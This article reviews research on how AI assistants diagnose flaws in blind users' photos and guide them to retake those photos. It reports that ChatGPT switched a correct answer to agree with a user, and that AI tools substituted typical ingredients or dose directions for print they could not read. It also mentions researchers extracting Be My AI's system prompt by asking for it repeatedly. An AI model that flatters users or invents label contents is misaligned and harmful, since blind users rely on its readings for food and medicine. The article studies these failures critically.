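Describing a photo's quality is useful when it explains why the assistant couldn't do something. Otherwise it can be unhelpful. The blind raters Huh and colleagues interviewed often took low-quality photos and found repeated remarks about blur unnecessary. If someone asks what colour a shirt is and the assistant tells them it is green, they gain nothing from learning that the picture was also blurred, unless they plan to post it or have asked how it came out.

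An assistant should explain that a photo is blurry when the blur affects the answer. In their instructions for AI judges, Zhao and colleagues list as faults a definitive answer to a blurry image, irrelevant content that makes the user listen longer, and guidance that leaves the user not knowing what to do. A remark about blur can be irrelevant if the assistant has answered the question, and can leave the user not knowing what to do if it hasn't.

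### What users think of photo feedback

For *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Tang and colleagues surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people in the United States in March 2025 about packaged products such as food, toiletries and cleaning supplies. All used screen readers and had regularly used at least one AI tool to describe images.

Two-thirds of those who answered the question (49 people) called taking a good photo the hardest part of the process. Most respondents (54 of 86) needed two or three photos to get the information they wanted. Another 20 needed one, and nine needed more than four. Some had physical disabilities that made it hard to hold the phone steady.

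Respondents also rated, from 1 (not at all) to 4 (to a great extent), how much each flaw affected the descriptions they got and how well their tool helped them notice it.

| Flaw | Effect on the description | Help in noticing the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | 3.54 | 2.75 |
| Blur | 3.50 | 2.74 |
| Distance to the object | 3.45 | 2.22 |
| Hand position | 3.35 | 2.12 |
| Lighting | 3.15 | 2.35 |
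| Rotation | 3.13 | 2.58 |

Respondents got the least help with distance and hand position, although they thought these mattered almost as much as blur. The effect ratings are impressions from people who couldn't inspect their photos, and 15 respondents weren't sure whether rotation made any difference.

Seeing AI already beeps to help users move an object or its barcode into view. Fourteen people praised the beeps, and one said they increased confidence in the camera angle. Another 27 had negative or mixed experiences. They found the beeps inaccurate, had trouble turning the product to find the barcode, or were prompted to fit a whole object into view when they wanted only a small part of it.

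Be My AI comments on a photo after the user has taken it, and may suggest taking another, calling a volunteer or asking whether the photo is in focus. Of the 47 people who commented on this feedback, 26 were positive and 21 were mixed or negative. One respondent was glad to know that a photo wasn't clear enough but found it "tough to figure out sometimes if it's a lighting, placement, or angle issue". Another complaint was that the app identified a problem without explaining how to correct it. "You have to tell someone how to fix it," one person wrote, adding that many users have been blind since birth and have no idea how to deal with photos.

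Garg and colleagues also asked people how confident they were that they knew why a tool had rejected a photo. The average was 2.39 out of 5, between "slightly" and "somewhat" confident, and only six people were very or extremely confident. If a tool tells users only that "the photo isn't good enough," most of them will therefore be unsure why.

Explanations are also missing from replies that seem successful. The error respondents reported most often was an accurate description that left out a crucial detail, such as "beans" without the kind. A listener can't tell whether the photo cut off the word or the model omitted it. If the word is outside the photo, the user needs another picture. If the model omitted it, a follow-up question might be enough.

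### How much flaws reduce accuracy

In their second study, Garg and colleagues tested four models on 1,859 product photos from VizWiz. At least four of five crowd workers had marked 729 of the photos as free of flaws. Each of the other 1,130 had at least one flaw that at least four workers had noticed. The researchers checked all of the models' 7,436 descriptions by hand and counted a description as correct only if it gave the product, brand and variety with no serious error.

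| Photos | Number | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flaws | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| Any flaw | 1,130 | 74.9% | 71.7% | 44.1% | 36.1% |
| Blur only | 143 | 78.3% | 79.0% | 49.7% | 51.7% |
| Bad framing only | 250 | 83.6% | 76.4% | 55.6% | 49.6% |
| Rotation only | 55 | 89.1% | 87.3% | 70.9% | 34.5% |
| Several flaws | 670 | 69.4% | 66.9% | 36.1% | 27.8% |

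The researchers used logistic regression to estimate the separate effect of each flaw on the odds of a correct description (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). Across the four models, blur cut these odds by 88%, bad framing by 85% and rotation by 80%. Accuracy fell less sharply than the odds. For GPT-4.1, blur cut the odds by 94%, from about 61 to 1 to just under 4 to 1, while accuracy fell from 98% to 79%.

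Rotation was the least harmful flaw for GPT-4.1, Gemini and Llama but the most harmful for Molmo. Gemini coped slightly worse with bad framing than with blur. A second flaw usually did less damage than it would have alone, probably because the first had already made the product hard to recognise.

A visible flaw is not enough reason to abstain. If GPT-4.1 had abstained on every flawed photo, users would have lost 846 correct descriptions to avoid 284 wrong or incomplete ones. That could still be worthwhile for medicines, where a wrong answer is far worse than having to take another photo. But the assistant should decide based on whether the flaw hides the detail the user asked about. A photo with a blurred background and a sharp date is good enough for a question about the date.

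Accuracy on blind people's flawed photos in general is probably lower than 75%. Garg and colleagues kept only photos that at least three of five crowd workers could caption, and dropped those whose product they couldn't identify themselves. They also didn't test expiry dates or ingredient lists, whose small print becomes illegible more easily than a brand name.

The prompt discouraged vague language and told the models not to mention blur or say that an object was only partly visible, so the study can't show whether the models would have explained the flaws usefully. GPT-4.1 sometimes mentioned missing details anyway. Shown a can of Manwich sloppy joe sauce with only part of the logo in view, it described a tomato-based product and said its brand and variety were not fully visible. Gemini called the same can Campbell's condensed tomato soup. The study counted both descriptions as incorrect,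 although GPT-4.1's would have warned the user that something was missing.

Another photo showed a 12-pack of Sprite Zero with the brand name out of frame. GPT-4.1 called it Dr Pepper Zero, and the other three models called it Pepsi. A model that had detected the missing name could have told the user that the photo showed a 12-pack of some zero-sugar drink but not the brand.

### How accurately models diagnose flaws

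To explain a failure, a model has to identify the flaw correctly. The most relevant measurements date back to 2020, when Chiu and colleagues trained an image classifier, software that only assigns labels, to detect the flaws that crowd workers had marked in blind people's photos.

| Flaw | Share of the classifier's warnings that were right | Share of flawed photos it detected |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | 80.1% | 80.1% |
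| Bad framing | 77.0% | 82.4% |
| Rotation | 72.6% | 69.8% |
| Too bright | 62.9% | 49.8% |
| Too dark | 58.5% | 57.3% |
| Obstruction | 53.6% | 39.7% |

The classifier did worst on the rarer flaws, which had few training examples. It missed three in five obstructions, and almost half of its obstruction warnings were wrong.

Chiu and colleagues also trained models to work out whether a question was unanswerable because the image was unrecognisable or because the image was recognisable but lacked the relevant content. The best model detected 79% of the cases with an unrecognisable image.

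Current vision-language models recognise far more than that classifier could, but they do not judge image quality reliably. *DistortBench* (Goyal, Eppa and Bannihatti Kumar, 2026) tested 18 models on 100 good photographs to which artificial flaws had been added. The models had to choose the type and severity of each flaw from four options, so guessing would score 25%. The best model, Qwen3.5 27B, scored 61.9%, and GPT-5.4 scored 51.6%. The majority vote of three people with imaging experience scored 65.7%.

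Severity was harder to judge than type. Individually, the three people named the right type of flaw 84% of the time and the right severity 70% of the time. All the models underrated flaws more often than they overrated them. GPT-5.4 was right about 73% of the strongest flaws but only 38% of the mildest. Letting a model reason before it answered lowered the score in four of five comparisons, so reasoning first is unlikely to help an assistant diagnose a photo.

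These results don't apply directly to a blind person's photo of a carton. Goyal and colleagues didn't test bad framing or a finger over the lens. Every picture they used had a flaw, so the scores don't show how often a model would report a flaw in a good photo. Blur was the easiest category, and GPT-5.4 scored 64% on it, compared with 51% on brightness and contrast. Both tests suggest that an assistant's explanations will be more reliable for blur than for bad lighting.

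Even an unreliable diagnosis can be useful while someone is taking photos. Hong and Gandhi (2022), in *Blind Users Accessing Their Training Images in Teachable Object Recognizers*, tested an app that blind people could train to recognise their own belongings. It told them in real time if an object was cropped or too small, a hand was in the picture, or the photo was blurred. The 12 participants found these descriptions useful, and their photos improved even though the app made mistakes. But they could adjust a shot and immediately hear whether the message changed. Someone who gets a wrong explanation after a single photo can't check it this way, so an assistant that isn't sure of the cause should say "probably" or leave the cause out.

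### Blur

People who have been blind since birth may know the word "blurry" without knowing what causes blur. Hong and Kacorri call for ways to assess photos without relying on visual cues. An explanation can instead refer to movement, distance, the direction of the light and parts of the object that the user can feel. It should also include which detail the flaw has hidden. Blind users have not tested the example sentences that follow.

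A model can detect that the letters on a packet are blurry, but blur has several possible causes. Smearing in one direction suggests that the phone or packet moved. A sharp background behind a blurry packet suggests that the camera focused on the background, perhaps because the packet was too close. Gonzalez and colleagues describe a participant who wanted a description of a Christmas ornament and photographed it from extremely close up.

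The model may also confuse blur with print that is too small because the phone was too far away. This mistake matters because moving closer would help with small print but make a focusing problem worse. If the smearing points to movement, the assistant could reply:

> "I can't read the day in the date. The phone or the carton moved during the photo, so the printed numbers are blurred together."

If the model can't determine whether movement or poor focus caused the blur, it should leave out the claim about movement. It can still report that the numbers are blurred together, which tells the user that the date is in the picture.

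### Darkness and glare

A dark picture can mean that the room is dark, that the object is black, or that the light is behind the object. The message "the photo is too dark" would puzzle someone who knows that the lamp is on. It might even lead them to add a second lamp in the wrong place. For a carton in front of a window, a better explanation is:

> "The light is coming from behind the carton. The carton blocks it, so the side facing the phone is too dark for me to read the print."

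An assistant can explain that something is blocking the light by comparing it to standing behind a wall and no longer feeling the sun, which makes sense to someone who has never seen. If the whole picture is dark, the assistant can say there is almost no light in the room and the lamp may be off, since many blind people would have no reason to notice.

Glare is light that bounces off a shiny surface into the camera. It leaves a white patch with no detail, which a model may mistake for a blank part of the label. A model may also confuse glare with a photo that is too bright all over. Researchers sometimes treat the two as the same. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026), which tested two small models on photos of food, imitated glare by brightening the entire image. Real glare often hides only a few words, so such a test is poor evidence of how well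 a model can detect it.

The phone itself may be the source. Chiu and colleagues found photos that were both too dark and too bright, mainly because the flash had come on automatically in a dark room without the user knowing. The surroundings stayed dark, and the flash left one bright spot. Photo files often record whether the flash fired, so an app may be able to check this instead of relying on the model's guess. The explanation could be:

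> "The phone's own light came on and bounced back off the shiny wrapper. It has wiped out the middle of the cooking instructions."

### Bad framing and rotation

The model can detect that a word or object is cut off at the edge of the picture. This may not be a flaw, since someone asking about a date may have filled the picture with the date on purpose. The model may also miss that something is cut off, for example by treating the visible part of an ingredients list as the whole list.

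"The left side is cut off" is a poor explanation because it could mean the left side of the picture, of the packet or of the user. The assistant can avoid this by referring to something that the user can feel:

> "The photo shows the carton from the base to about halfway up. The first part of the name is at the end with the screw cap, which is outside the photo."

Software can easily turn a rotated photo upright without the user's help, but models are surprisingly bad at telling which way to turn it. In *RotBench*, Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025) showed models photos in four positions and asked how far each had been rotated. The figures below come from 50 photos, mostly of people and scenes.

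| Correct answers | Upright | Upside down | Quarter turn anticlockwise | Quarter turn clockwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 81% | 41% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 72% | 50% | 40% |

Newer versions of these models exist, but an assistant shouldn't tell a user to turn a packet left or right unless its developer has tested that ability. It is safer for the app to try all four orientations itself. Niu and colleagues had GPT-4o judge four copies of each photo, each turned by a different amount, and combined the answers by majority vote. Its accuracy on clockwise quarter turns rose from 21% to 86%.

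If turning the picture makes the print readable, the assistant doesn't need to mention rotation at all. If the small print remains unreadable, the explanation could be:

> "The carton is lying on its side in the photo. I can read the large words, but the small writing runs up and down, and I can't make it out."

### Something in the way

A finger over the lens usually appears as a large, featureless area, which a model can confuse with darkness or with an object in the background. A hand holding the packet is easier to recognise, but it is a problem only if it covers the relevant print. The two cases need different explanations because the user has to move a finger off the phone in one and off the packet in the other. For a hand on the packet, the assistant could reply:

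> "Your thumb is covering the end of the date. I can read 'March', but not the year."

Among photo flaws, survey respondents got the least help with hand position, and the 2020 classifier was also worst at detecting obstructions. A mistaken warning about an obstruction does little harm, because if the assistant says that something, possibly a fingertip, is covering part of the lens, the user can check by touch in a second or two.

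### The label is on the other side

When the relevant print is on another side, the model may have a sharp picture of a logo, a recipe or a barcode, and no date. It can confuse this with a date that is present but too faint or small to detect. It may also conclude that the packet has no date, although it has seen only one side. The most useful thing to tell the user is that the photo itself is fine:

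> "The photo is clear. It shows the front of the carton, with the name and a picture of the soup. There's no date on this side."

If the model doesn't say that the date is missing from the photographed side, a user might hold the phone more steadily and photograph the same side again. The model should say the date is missing only if it can read the small print on that side. Otherwise it should say that it can't tell whether the date is there.

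Cans and bottles are harder because they have no separate sides. One survey respondent had to keep rotating a can to piece the information together, and another couldn't get all the instructions from rounded bottles such as eye drops. In the product test, rounded labels alone barely affected GPT-4.1's accuracy, but the test required only the product's name and variety. With a can, the assistant could explain that the writing continues around the curve, out of the camera's view.

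### Photos with several flaws

Of the 1,130 flawed photos in the product test, 670 had more than one flaw. For photos like these, an assistant should name the flaw that is hiding the answer. Listing every flaw would give the user several things to fix, some of which might not matter.

Garg and colleagues give an example with two photos of a box of Mucinex, a cough medicine. Both photos were blurred and showed the box sideways, but the first cut off half of the "M". None of the four models fully identified the product in that photo. GPT-4.1 and Gemini read the brand but left out "maximum strength", and the other two called the medicine "Aucinex". Three of the four fully identified the product in the second photo, which showed the whole "M". Two photos can't prove that the framing made the difference. If it did, telling the user that the first photo was blurred would have been accurate but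 would have led them to fix the wrong problem.

Sometimes two flaws both hide the answer, and fixing one would only lead to another failed photo. The assistant should then mention both:

> "Only half of the date is in the photo, and your thumb is covering part of that half."

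## Asking for a better photo

An assistant that has worked out what is wrong with a photo can ask the user to take another. Many such requests amount to "please provide a clearer image", which doesn't explain how to take one. A sighted person can adjust the phone until the picture on the screen looks right, but a blind person needs to know what to move, which way, how far, and how to tell whether it worked.

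### Instructions a blind user can follow

The assistant should first tell the user what to move. If the start of a word is outside the left edge of the picture, moving the phone left will bring it into view, but moving the packet they are photographing left will push it further out, and "move it left" could mean either. If the lighting is bad, the user may need to move the lamp instead.

Directions should refer to the user's body. When someone holds a phone upright and uses the rear camera, the left of the picture is also the user's left, but that changes if the phone is on its side. If the phone is flat above a table, "up" in the picture usually means away from the user, but a user who hears "up" will probably raise the phone towards the ceiling. An app can use the phone's motion sensors to work out how the user is holding it and convert the direction before giving it.

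Instructions that give a distance are easier to follow if the user slides the phone instead of turning it. Sliding it 5 cm to the right moves the view of a packet 5 cm to the right, however far away the packet is. The effect of turning the phone depends on the distance to the packet, which the assistant may not know. The assistant can also use the packet as the unit of distance, because it can judge from the picture that it needs to see another half a packet without knowing the packet's size.

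| Vague request | What is wrong | Instruction | How the user can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Please provide a clearer image." | The phone is too close to focus | Keep the can still and move the phone back until it is a hand's length away. | With the heel of your hand on the phone, your fingertips just reach the can. |
| "Make sure the whole label is in view." | The top of the carton is cut off | Leave the carton standing and raise the phone by half the carton's height. | The next reply includes the first word of the name. |
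| "Make sure the room is well lit." | The window is behind the carton | Turn right round, still holding the carton in front of you. | The sounds from the window now come from behind you. |
| "Try a different angle." | The date is on another side | Keep the phone still and turn the carton until the next flat side faces it. | You can feel that you have passed one corner. |

A user can't always check the result by touch. In the second row, only the next photo will show whether the phone moved far enough, so the assistant's next reply needs to say whether the change helped. The assistant should also ask for one change at a time, unless two flaws are both hiding the answer. Someone who steps back, turns on a lamp and rotates the can may fix one problem while causing another, and won't know which change to undo.

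### What Be My AI users get

Several participants in the Be My AI diaries asked the app how to take a better picture. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues report that its advice was generic, such as holding the camera steady or making sure the room was well lit. In most cases, the problem was poor focus or an object partly outside the picture, so the advice often didn't address it. One man wanted short cues like the "centered" and "tilt left" he heard when taking ordinary photos on his iPhone.

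Participants also had trouble with positions such as "top left of the image", since they couldn't tell where the image began. Some preferred directions relative to their own hand, and others relative to an object whose location they knew, such as a laptop. One woman told the app she was going to photograph herself touching a bottle, and asked whether she needed to go left, right, up or down. This was clever because she could feel where her hand was and the app could see it. An assistant could suggest this to others, as long as the hand doesn't cover the print.

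The app's instructions may explain part of the problem. Gonzalez Penuela, Arias-Russi and Capriles (2025) repeatedly asked Be My AI for its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, and published the prompt it revealed in *Guiding Multimodal Large Language Models with Blind and Low Vision People*. The wording may not be exact, because a model can misquote its own prompt. In this version, if the assistant can't solve the problem at first, it is "allowed to ask for more details or a new picture from a different angle", and for whatever else it believes will help.

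So the prompt permits a retake request but gives no guidance on wording one. It does mention that the user is blind, which evidently wasn't enough to produce usable directions. A developer could add a more specific rule:

When an assistant needs another photo, it should ask for one change. It should name the thing to move, give the direction relative to the user's body, and give the distance in hand lengths or as a fraction of the object. It should never ask the user to check the screen.

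A rule like this would be easy to test, but it can't help a model that gets the direction wrong.

### Training models to give directions

In *VIAssist*, Yang, He and colleagues (2024) first tested how GPT-4V advised people on retaking photos, adding a request for such advice to each question. One photo showed a yellow sign on which only "n Door" was visible. GPT-4V recognised that some of the text was missing and gave six numbered tips, which included stepping back if too close or closer if too far away, and looking at the screen before taking the photo. None of the tips was to aim the camera further left, where the missing letters were.

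Yang and colleagues trained an open model to give better advice, using 300 examples, each with a photo, a question and a reply written by a person. The examples covered six situations, with 50 for each: a good photo, an object completely out of view, an object partly out of view, a wrong distance, poor image quality, and a question unrelated to the photo. The trained model, VIAssist, gave more specific instructions, such as to move the camera left and take another photo.

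On 50 new images, VIAssist's replies were closer to the human-written ones than those of the best model not trained for this task. It scored 0.21 higher on BERTScore, which compares the meaning of two texts, and 0.31 higher on ROUGE, which counts shared words. Neither measure is suitable for checking directions, because "move the camera to the left" and "move the camera to the right" are almost the same text, but one sends the user the wrong way. Unlike GPT-4V, VIAssist had also been trained on replies in the same style as the test answers. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that VIAssist sometimes gave inaccurate advice, and they didn't test whether anyone could follow its advice.

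*Right this way* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) measured whether a model chose the right direction to move the camera. The model received a photo and a question, then chose whether to move the camera left, right, up or down, leave it where it was, or conclude that moving it wouldn't help.

For the test, 26 people reviewed about 1,400 unanswerable VizWiz questions and picked the most promising movement for each photo. Four others checked their choices. The researchers left out photos that needed other changes, such as zooming or better light, and photos that people disagreed on. That left 291 photos for which one of the four movements might reveal the answer, and 230 for which nothing was likely to help. Left and right made up 68% of the movements. The researchers then added 300 answerable questions, for a total of 821.

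Collecting enough real examples for training would have been slow, so Liu and colleagues made them from good photos in four steps:

1. They took an answerable question whose photo came with a marked area showing where the answer was, and checked that the model could answer it.
2. They cut off part of that area from one side, for example the left.
3. They asked the model the same question again.
4. If the model now failed, they labelled the cropped photo with the side they had removed, here "left". If it still answered correctly, the label was "leave it unchanged".

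They also paired questions with unrelated photos to create cases where moving the camera wouldn't help. With cropped photos, the correct direction to move the camera is known because the missing part was in the original photo. But a cropped photo is otherwise as good as the original, whereas a blind user's badly framed photo may also be dark or blurred.

| Model | Correct on all 821 | Correct on the 291 needing a movement |
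|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 17% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, no extra training | 60% | 19% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B, no extra training | 53% | 1% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B, trained version with the best overall score | 63% | 43% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B, trained version with the best directions | 54% | 52% |

GPT-4o did barely better than guessing when the camera needed to move. Its overall score was respectable only because it got about 83% of the other questions right. Trained models did much better and were less likely to choose the opposite direction, but the best of them still missed almost half of the movements. A user who follows a wrong direction has to take one photo to discover the mistake and another to correct it.

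These are 2024 models, and current ones are probably better. The test also left out distances and diagonal movements, which a user would need to know, although Liu and colleagues point out that the size of each crop could be used to teach distance. More importantly, the correct answers were sighted people's guesses about what lay outside an old photo, and nobody could go back and take a second photo to check them.

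*VisAssist* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a real retake. Visually impaired volunteers recorded 13,413 videos of up to 15 seconds, each with a spoken question. At least two annotators worked on each video. If the video didn't answer the question, they added an instruction, such as to move the camera slightly left. Some volunteers got this feedback immediately and filmed again, and the researchers linked the videos from each attempt.

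About 17% of the videos have a filming instruction. Roughly 90% of all the videos already showed the answer, so some instructions must be for videos that were good enough. When the answer was missing, the main reasons were that the object was partly or fully out of view or that the video hadn't captured a key detail. Wrong distance and motion blur were less common.

Gao and colleagues trained four open models to answer the question and then tell the user how to film. None scored above 1.9 out of 5, but that score combines the answer with the advice, so it doesn't show how good the advice was. In a separate test of answers alone, models often couldn't tell missing information from information that was there but badly filmed, and an assistant that confuses the two will give the wrong instruction.

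The linked videos could show how often a second attempt succeeded, but the published scores measure only how well a model's text matches the annotators' text. The best evidence on outcomes is the 66% success rate of further photos in the Be My AI diaries. Those users had received generic advice or none, so the figure doesn't show how much specific directions would help.

### How sighted helpers guide a retake

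Sighted helpers often correct the view before the user asks a question. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues give the example of a Be My Eyes assistant who asks, "The room is dark, can you turn on a light?" The assistant names the problem and a fix in one short sentence. Because the helper can watch the result, they don't need to list other possible problems in case the first guess is wrong.

Even good human advice was slow when users sent single photos. At the average reply times in the 2010 VizWiz trial, a user who needed one retake would have waited about four and a half minutes in all, not counting the time spent taking the photos. A user whose first two photos failed would have waited nearly seven and a half minutes.

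A video call removes the wait between attempts, but someone has to be available to answer. Chang, Natalie and colleagues (2025) note in *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* that Be My Eyes volunteers may not always be available and that Aira's professional service can cost $65 a month. They also cite research showing that helpers find it demanding to interpret and describe a moving scene at the same time. An AI model can reply within seconds at any hour, which would be an advantage if its directions were as good as a person's.

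### Live guidance

Live guidance replaces retaking the photo with a continuous camera view and spoken corrections. Chang and colleagues tested an early version, ChatGPT's Advanced Voice with Video, which OpenAI released in December 2024. Six blind people and two with low vision used it for tasks such as reading labels, telling spice bottles apart and finding an umbrella.

Asking for a better photo worked well for one man who wanted to read the label on a chocolate bar. ChatGPT first asked him to angle the bar to reduce the glare, which assumed that he could see the glare. When he replied that he wasn't sure how, it gave him a specific movement, telling him to tilt the bar slightly away from the light. He did so and asked whether that was better. ChatGPT confirmed that it was, then read the label.

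Another participant began rotating a spice bottle and asked ChatGPT to tell him when it could read the main label. It agreed, but the system spoke only when a user spoke to it, so it stayed silent while he turned the bottle all the way round. He reasonably concluded that it couldn't read the label. Someone else had to ask "Do you see the umbrella?" 18 times before finding it. In practice, this kind of live video was a quick series of retakes, and the user had to request each one.

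ChatGPT sometimes did not address the camera problem. A woman holding two seasoning bottles asked about the ingredients, which were not listed on the sides facing the camera. ChatGPT told her what such seasonings usually contain instead of asking her to turn the bottles. When she asked it to check the label, it repeated the list and asked whether she could read the label herself. Participants rarely got better directions by telling ChatGPT that they were blind.

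The system also tended to agree with users. It correctly identified two bottles as ruby grapefruit, but when the user asked if it was sure they weren't peppermint citrus, it changed its answer to peppermint citrus. An assistant saying "Yes, that's much better" is therefore weak evidence that the view has improved. The assistant should show that a correction worked by reading out something it couldn't read before, as ChatGPT did with the chocolate bar.

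Google launched Guided Vision in Gemini Live on 1 October 2026. Keverenge (2026), in *Gemini Live's camera just became much more useful for accessibility*, reports that the feature can direct a user to pan right, tilt down or step back when it needs a better view. Google developed it with Aira and more than 1,000 of Aira's testers. It runs on phones with Android 9 or later wherever Gemini Live is available, and users can start it from TalkBack, Android's screen reader.

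These cues are much more useful than a request for a clearer image because each includes an action and most include a direction. But they leave out the distance, and "pan" may confuse someone who doesn't know whether to turn the phone or slide it. There seem to be no published figures on how often the cues lead to a readable view, or how long that takes. Keverenge warns against relying on Guided Vision for navigation or detecting obstacles, so "step back" is safe advice only if the user already knows what is behind them. For a packet, moving the phone back is safer and usually enough.

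Aira's *Introducing Project Astra* describes an earlier trial of a live assistant from Google in which human interpreters supervised sessions for safety. A similar trial would be a good way to measure camera guidance, because the interpreter could note whether each direction was right and whether the user got a readable view.

### Reading the date on a can in three photos

Suppose someone photographs a can and asks when it expires. The assistant would base each instruction on what the last photo showed.

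| Photo | What it shows | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The front of the can, sharp and well lit, with no date | "The photo is clear. It shows the front of a can of chickpeas, with no date. The date is often on the bottom. Stand the can upside down on a table. Hold the phone flat above it, a hand's length away, with the top of the phone pointing away from you." |
| 2 | The bottom of the can, cut off by the right edge of the picture, with "MAR" visible | "The date is on the bottom, and the month is March. The year is outside the picture. Leave the can where it is and slide the phone to your right by half the width of the can." |
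| 3 | The whole of the bottom | "Best before March 2028." |

The first reply is long because the user has to set up a new position. Putting the can on the table leaves one hand free to measure the distance, and fixing the way the phone points makes "right" mean the same thing to the user and the assistant. The second reply can be shorter because only the phone has to move. It also confirms that the user was right to turn the can over, so they won't start searching the other sides.

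Other results would have required different instructions. If the second photo had shown a clean, sharp bottom with no date, the assistant should have suggested photographing the lid. If the third photo had cut off the other side of the can, the user would have moved the phone too far, and the assistant should have told them to slide it back half as far. If the third photo had looked the same as the second, repeating the instruction would probably not have helped. The assistant could instead have asked the user to put a fingertip on the right-hand rim, then given the next direction relative to the finger.

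All this depends on the assistant remembering which sides it has seen and what it has already suggested. In the 2025 study, ChatGPT's live video often failed to do this and sent people back to places they had already searched.

### When to stop asking

At some point, another photo is no longer worth the effort. A simple rule compares it with the user's next-best option, such as asking a neighbour or calling a volunteer. Let t be the time that one more photo takes, including listening to the reply, and T the time that the other option takes. Let q be the chance that the next photo will provide the answer. If the other option always works, going straight to it takes T. Trying one more photo first takes, on average,

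t + (1 − q) × T

The photo is worth taking if this is less than T, which gives

q > t / T

If a photo takes 40 seconds and a call takes three minutes, another photo is worth trying only if it has at least a 22% chance of success. If a friend in the same room could answer in a minute, including the time to interrupt them, that threshold rises to 67%, and the user might as well ask the friend.

Each failed photo usually lowers the chance that the next will succeed, because it suggests a problem that more photos can't solve, such as a date that has rubbed off. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the user can capture the date at all and that, if so, each retake has a 50% chance of succeeding. The first retake then has a 40% chance. If it fails, the chance that the date can be captured drops from 80% to 0.4 / 0.6, or 67%, so the second retake has a 33% chance. These illustrative numbers give a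 70% chance of success within three retakes, close to the 66% in the Be My AI diaries.

| Retake | Chance of success if all earlier ones failed | Worth it if a call takes 3 minutes? | Worth it if help takes 10 minutes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | Yes | Yes |
| Second | 33% | Yes | Yes |
| Third | 25% | Yes | Yes |
| Fourth | 17% | No | Yes |
| Fifth | 10% | No | Yes |
| Sixth | 6% | No | No |

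If the alternative is a three-minute call, trying up to three retakes and calling only if they all fail would take 134 seconds on average, compared with 180 for calling straight away. Allowing a fourth retake would raise the average to 137 seconds.

An assistant shouldn't apply this as a fixed limit, because a failed photo can still bring the answer closer. In the example with the can, the second photo revealed the month and showed that the year was just outside the picture, so the third had a much better chance than the first two. A practical default would be to suggest stopping after two retakes in a row that neither make new print readable nor rule out another side. Some of the longest conversations in the Be My AI diaries continued because the app's replies sounded encouraging. These conversations had a median of more than ten turns and mixed results.

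Whether another photo is worthwhile depends on more than time. Some users would rather take six photos than call a stranger, which has the same effect in the formula as a larger T. Others have tired arms or a pan on the stove and may want to stop sooner. Each photo also gives the model another chance to invent an answer. If 5% of photos led to a confident wrong date, the plan above, which uses two retakes on average, would carry a risk of about 10%. The assistant can't know all of this, so after two failures without progress it should say that another photo is unlikely to work and let the user decide.

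### Users who cannot hold the camera steady

"Hold the phone steady" is useless advice for someone with a tremor, weak hands or only one free hand. Instead of repeating it, the assistant should suggest another method, such as resting the phone or both elbows on a table, or propping the phone against something heavy and moving the object instead. More light also helps, because the camera can then take the picture faster, with less blur from movement.

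Pressing the shutter button can shake the phone. Guided Frame, a feature of Google's Pixel phones, removes that step. Google's *4 new AI-powered Pixel and Android accessibility updates* describes spoken prompts to tilt or pan the phone before the camera takes the photo automatically. Google says the feature also uses vibrations, which could help in a noisy place. But Guided Frame responds to whether the subject is in view, not to the user's question, so it could take a well-framed photo of a can with the date on the other side.

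A short video may be easier still. Gao and colleagues found that some of their volunteers' shaky videos contained a single clear frame that was enough to answer the question. Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well with a few automatically selected frames as with one frame every two seconds. An app could record for several seconds while the user slowly turns a can, then look for the sharpest view of the print. The user would have to keep the can roughly in front of the camera, but wouldn't have to hold it still at the right moment.

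Users shouldn't have to explain a tremor every time they ask about a tin. If a user has mentioned the tremor and agreed to let the assistant remember it, the assistant can start by suggesting the table or the video the next time it needs a better photo.

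## Offering other help when the photo fails

An assistant that can't answer from the photo, and has stopped asking for new ones, may still be able to help by describing what else is visible, drawing on general knowledge, suggesting a check that doesn't need sight, or directing the user to another tool or a person. The table shows these options for someone who wants to know what is in a can when glare hides most of the label.

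| Kind of help | What the assistant could offer | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Other visible details | The label has a picture of something small and red | It could be kidney beans or cherry tomatoes |
| General knowledge | The name is usually on the opposite side of the can too | This can may be an exception |
| Touch, sound or smell | Shake the can and listen | Two kinds of bean sound alike |
| Another tool | Scan the barcode | The product may not be in the database |
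| A person | Call a volunteer by video | The user may have to wait, and a stranger sees the kitchen |

### When general knowledge helps and when it misleads

In VizWiz-LF, both the describers and GPT-4V added general knowledge to some of their replies. General knowledge helps when it guides the user's next photo or check. For example, if an assistant mentions that expiry dates are usually near the top, the user can photograph the top of the packet to find out whether the date is there. If the tip is wrong, the user has taken only one extra photo.

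General knowledge is harmful when the assistant gives a typical fact in place of what it couldn't read in the photo. A user who hears "the dose is two tablets" may take two tablets without finding out that their box holds a stronger version.

Users have little reason to suspect a substitution. One of the Be My AI diarists told Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues that she trusted what the app read from packages because it "would not invent information". Someone who believes that will assume every ingredient the app mentions is printed on the packet. The six participants in *Towards Understanding the Use of MLLM-Enabled Applications for Visual Interpretation* (2025), apparently an early analysis of the VisionPal diaries, trusted the app even for advice on medicine doses.

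The American Foundation for the Blind, a US non-profit, gives an example of such a mistake. Hanuschock and Silverman (2026), in *Innovation for Access*, quote someone who used AI to read the directions on a tube of skin medicine. The AI replied, "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day". Nobody knows whether it misread the tube or produced directions typical of some other medicine. The user caught the error because a tube doesn't contain tablets, and resolved to confirm such things with a person in future. The error would have been much harder to catch if the AI had said "apply twice a day" for a cream meant for use once a day.

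A small assumption can change the meaning of a text. For *Misfitting With AI*, Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 blind people in the United States in autumn 2023 about how they verify AI output. All of them used Seeing AI, but only seven used Be My AI, so most of their experience was with older tools. One participant had a work document with the deadline "10/01", which Seeing AI read out as October 1st when it meant 10 January. If the app had read out the figures as printed, the user could have considered both dates.

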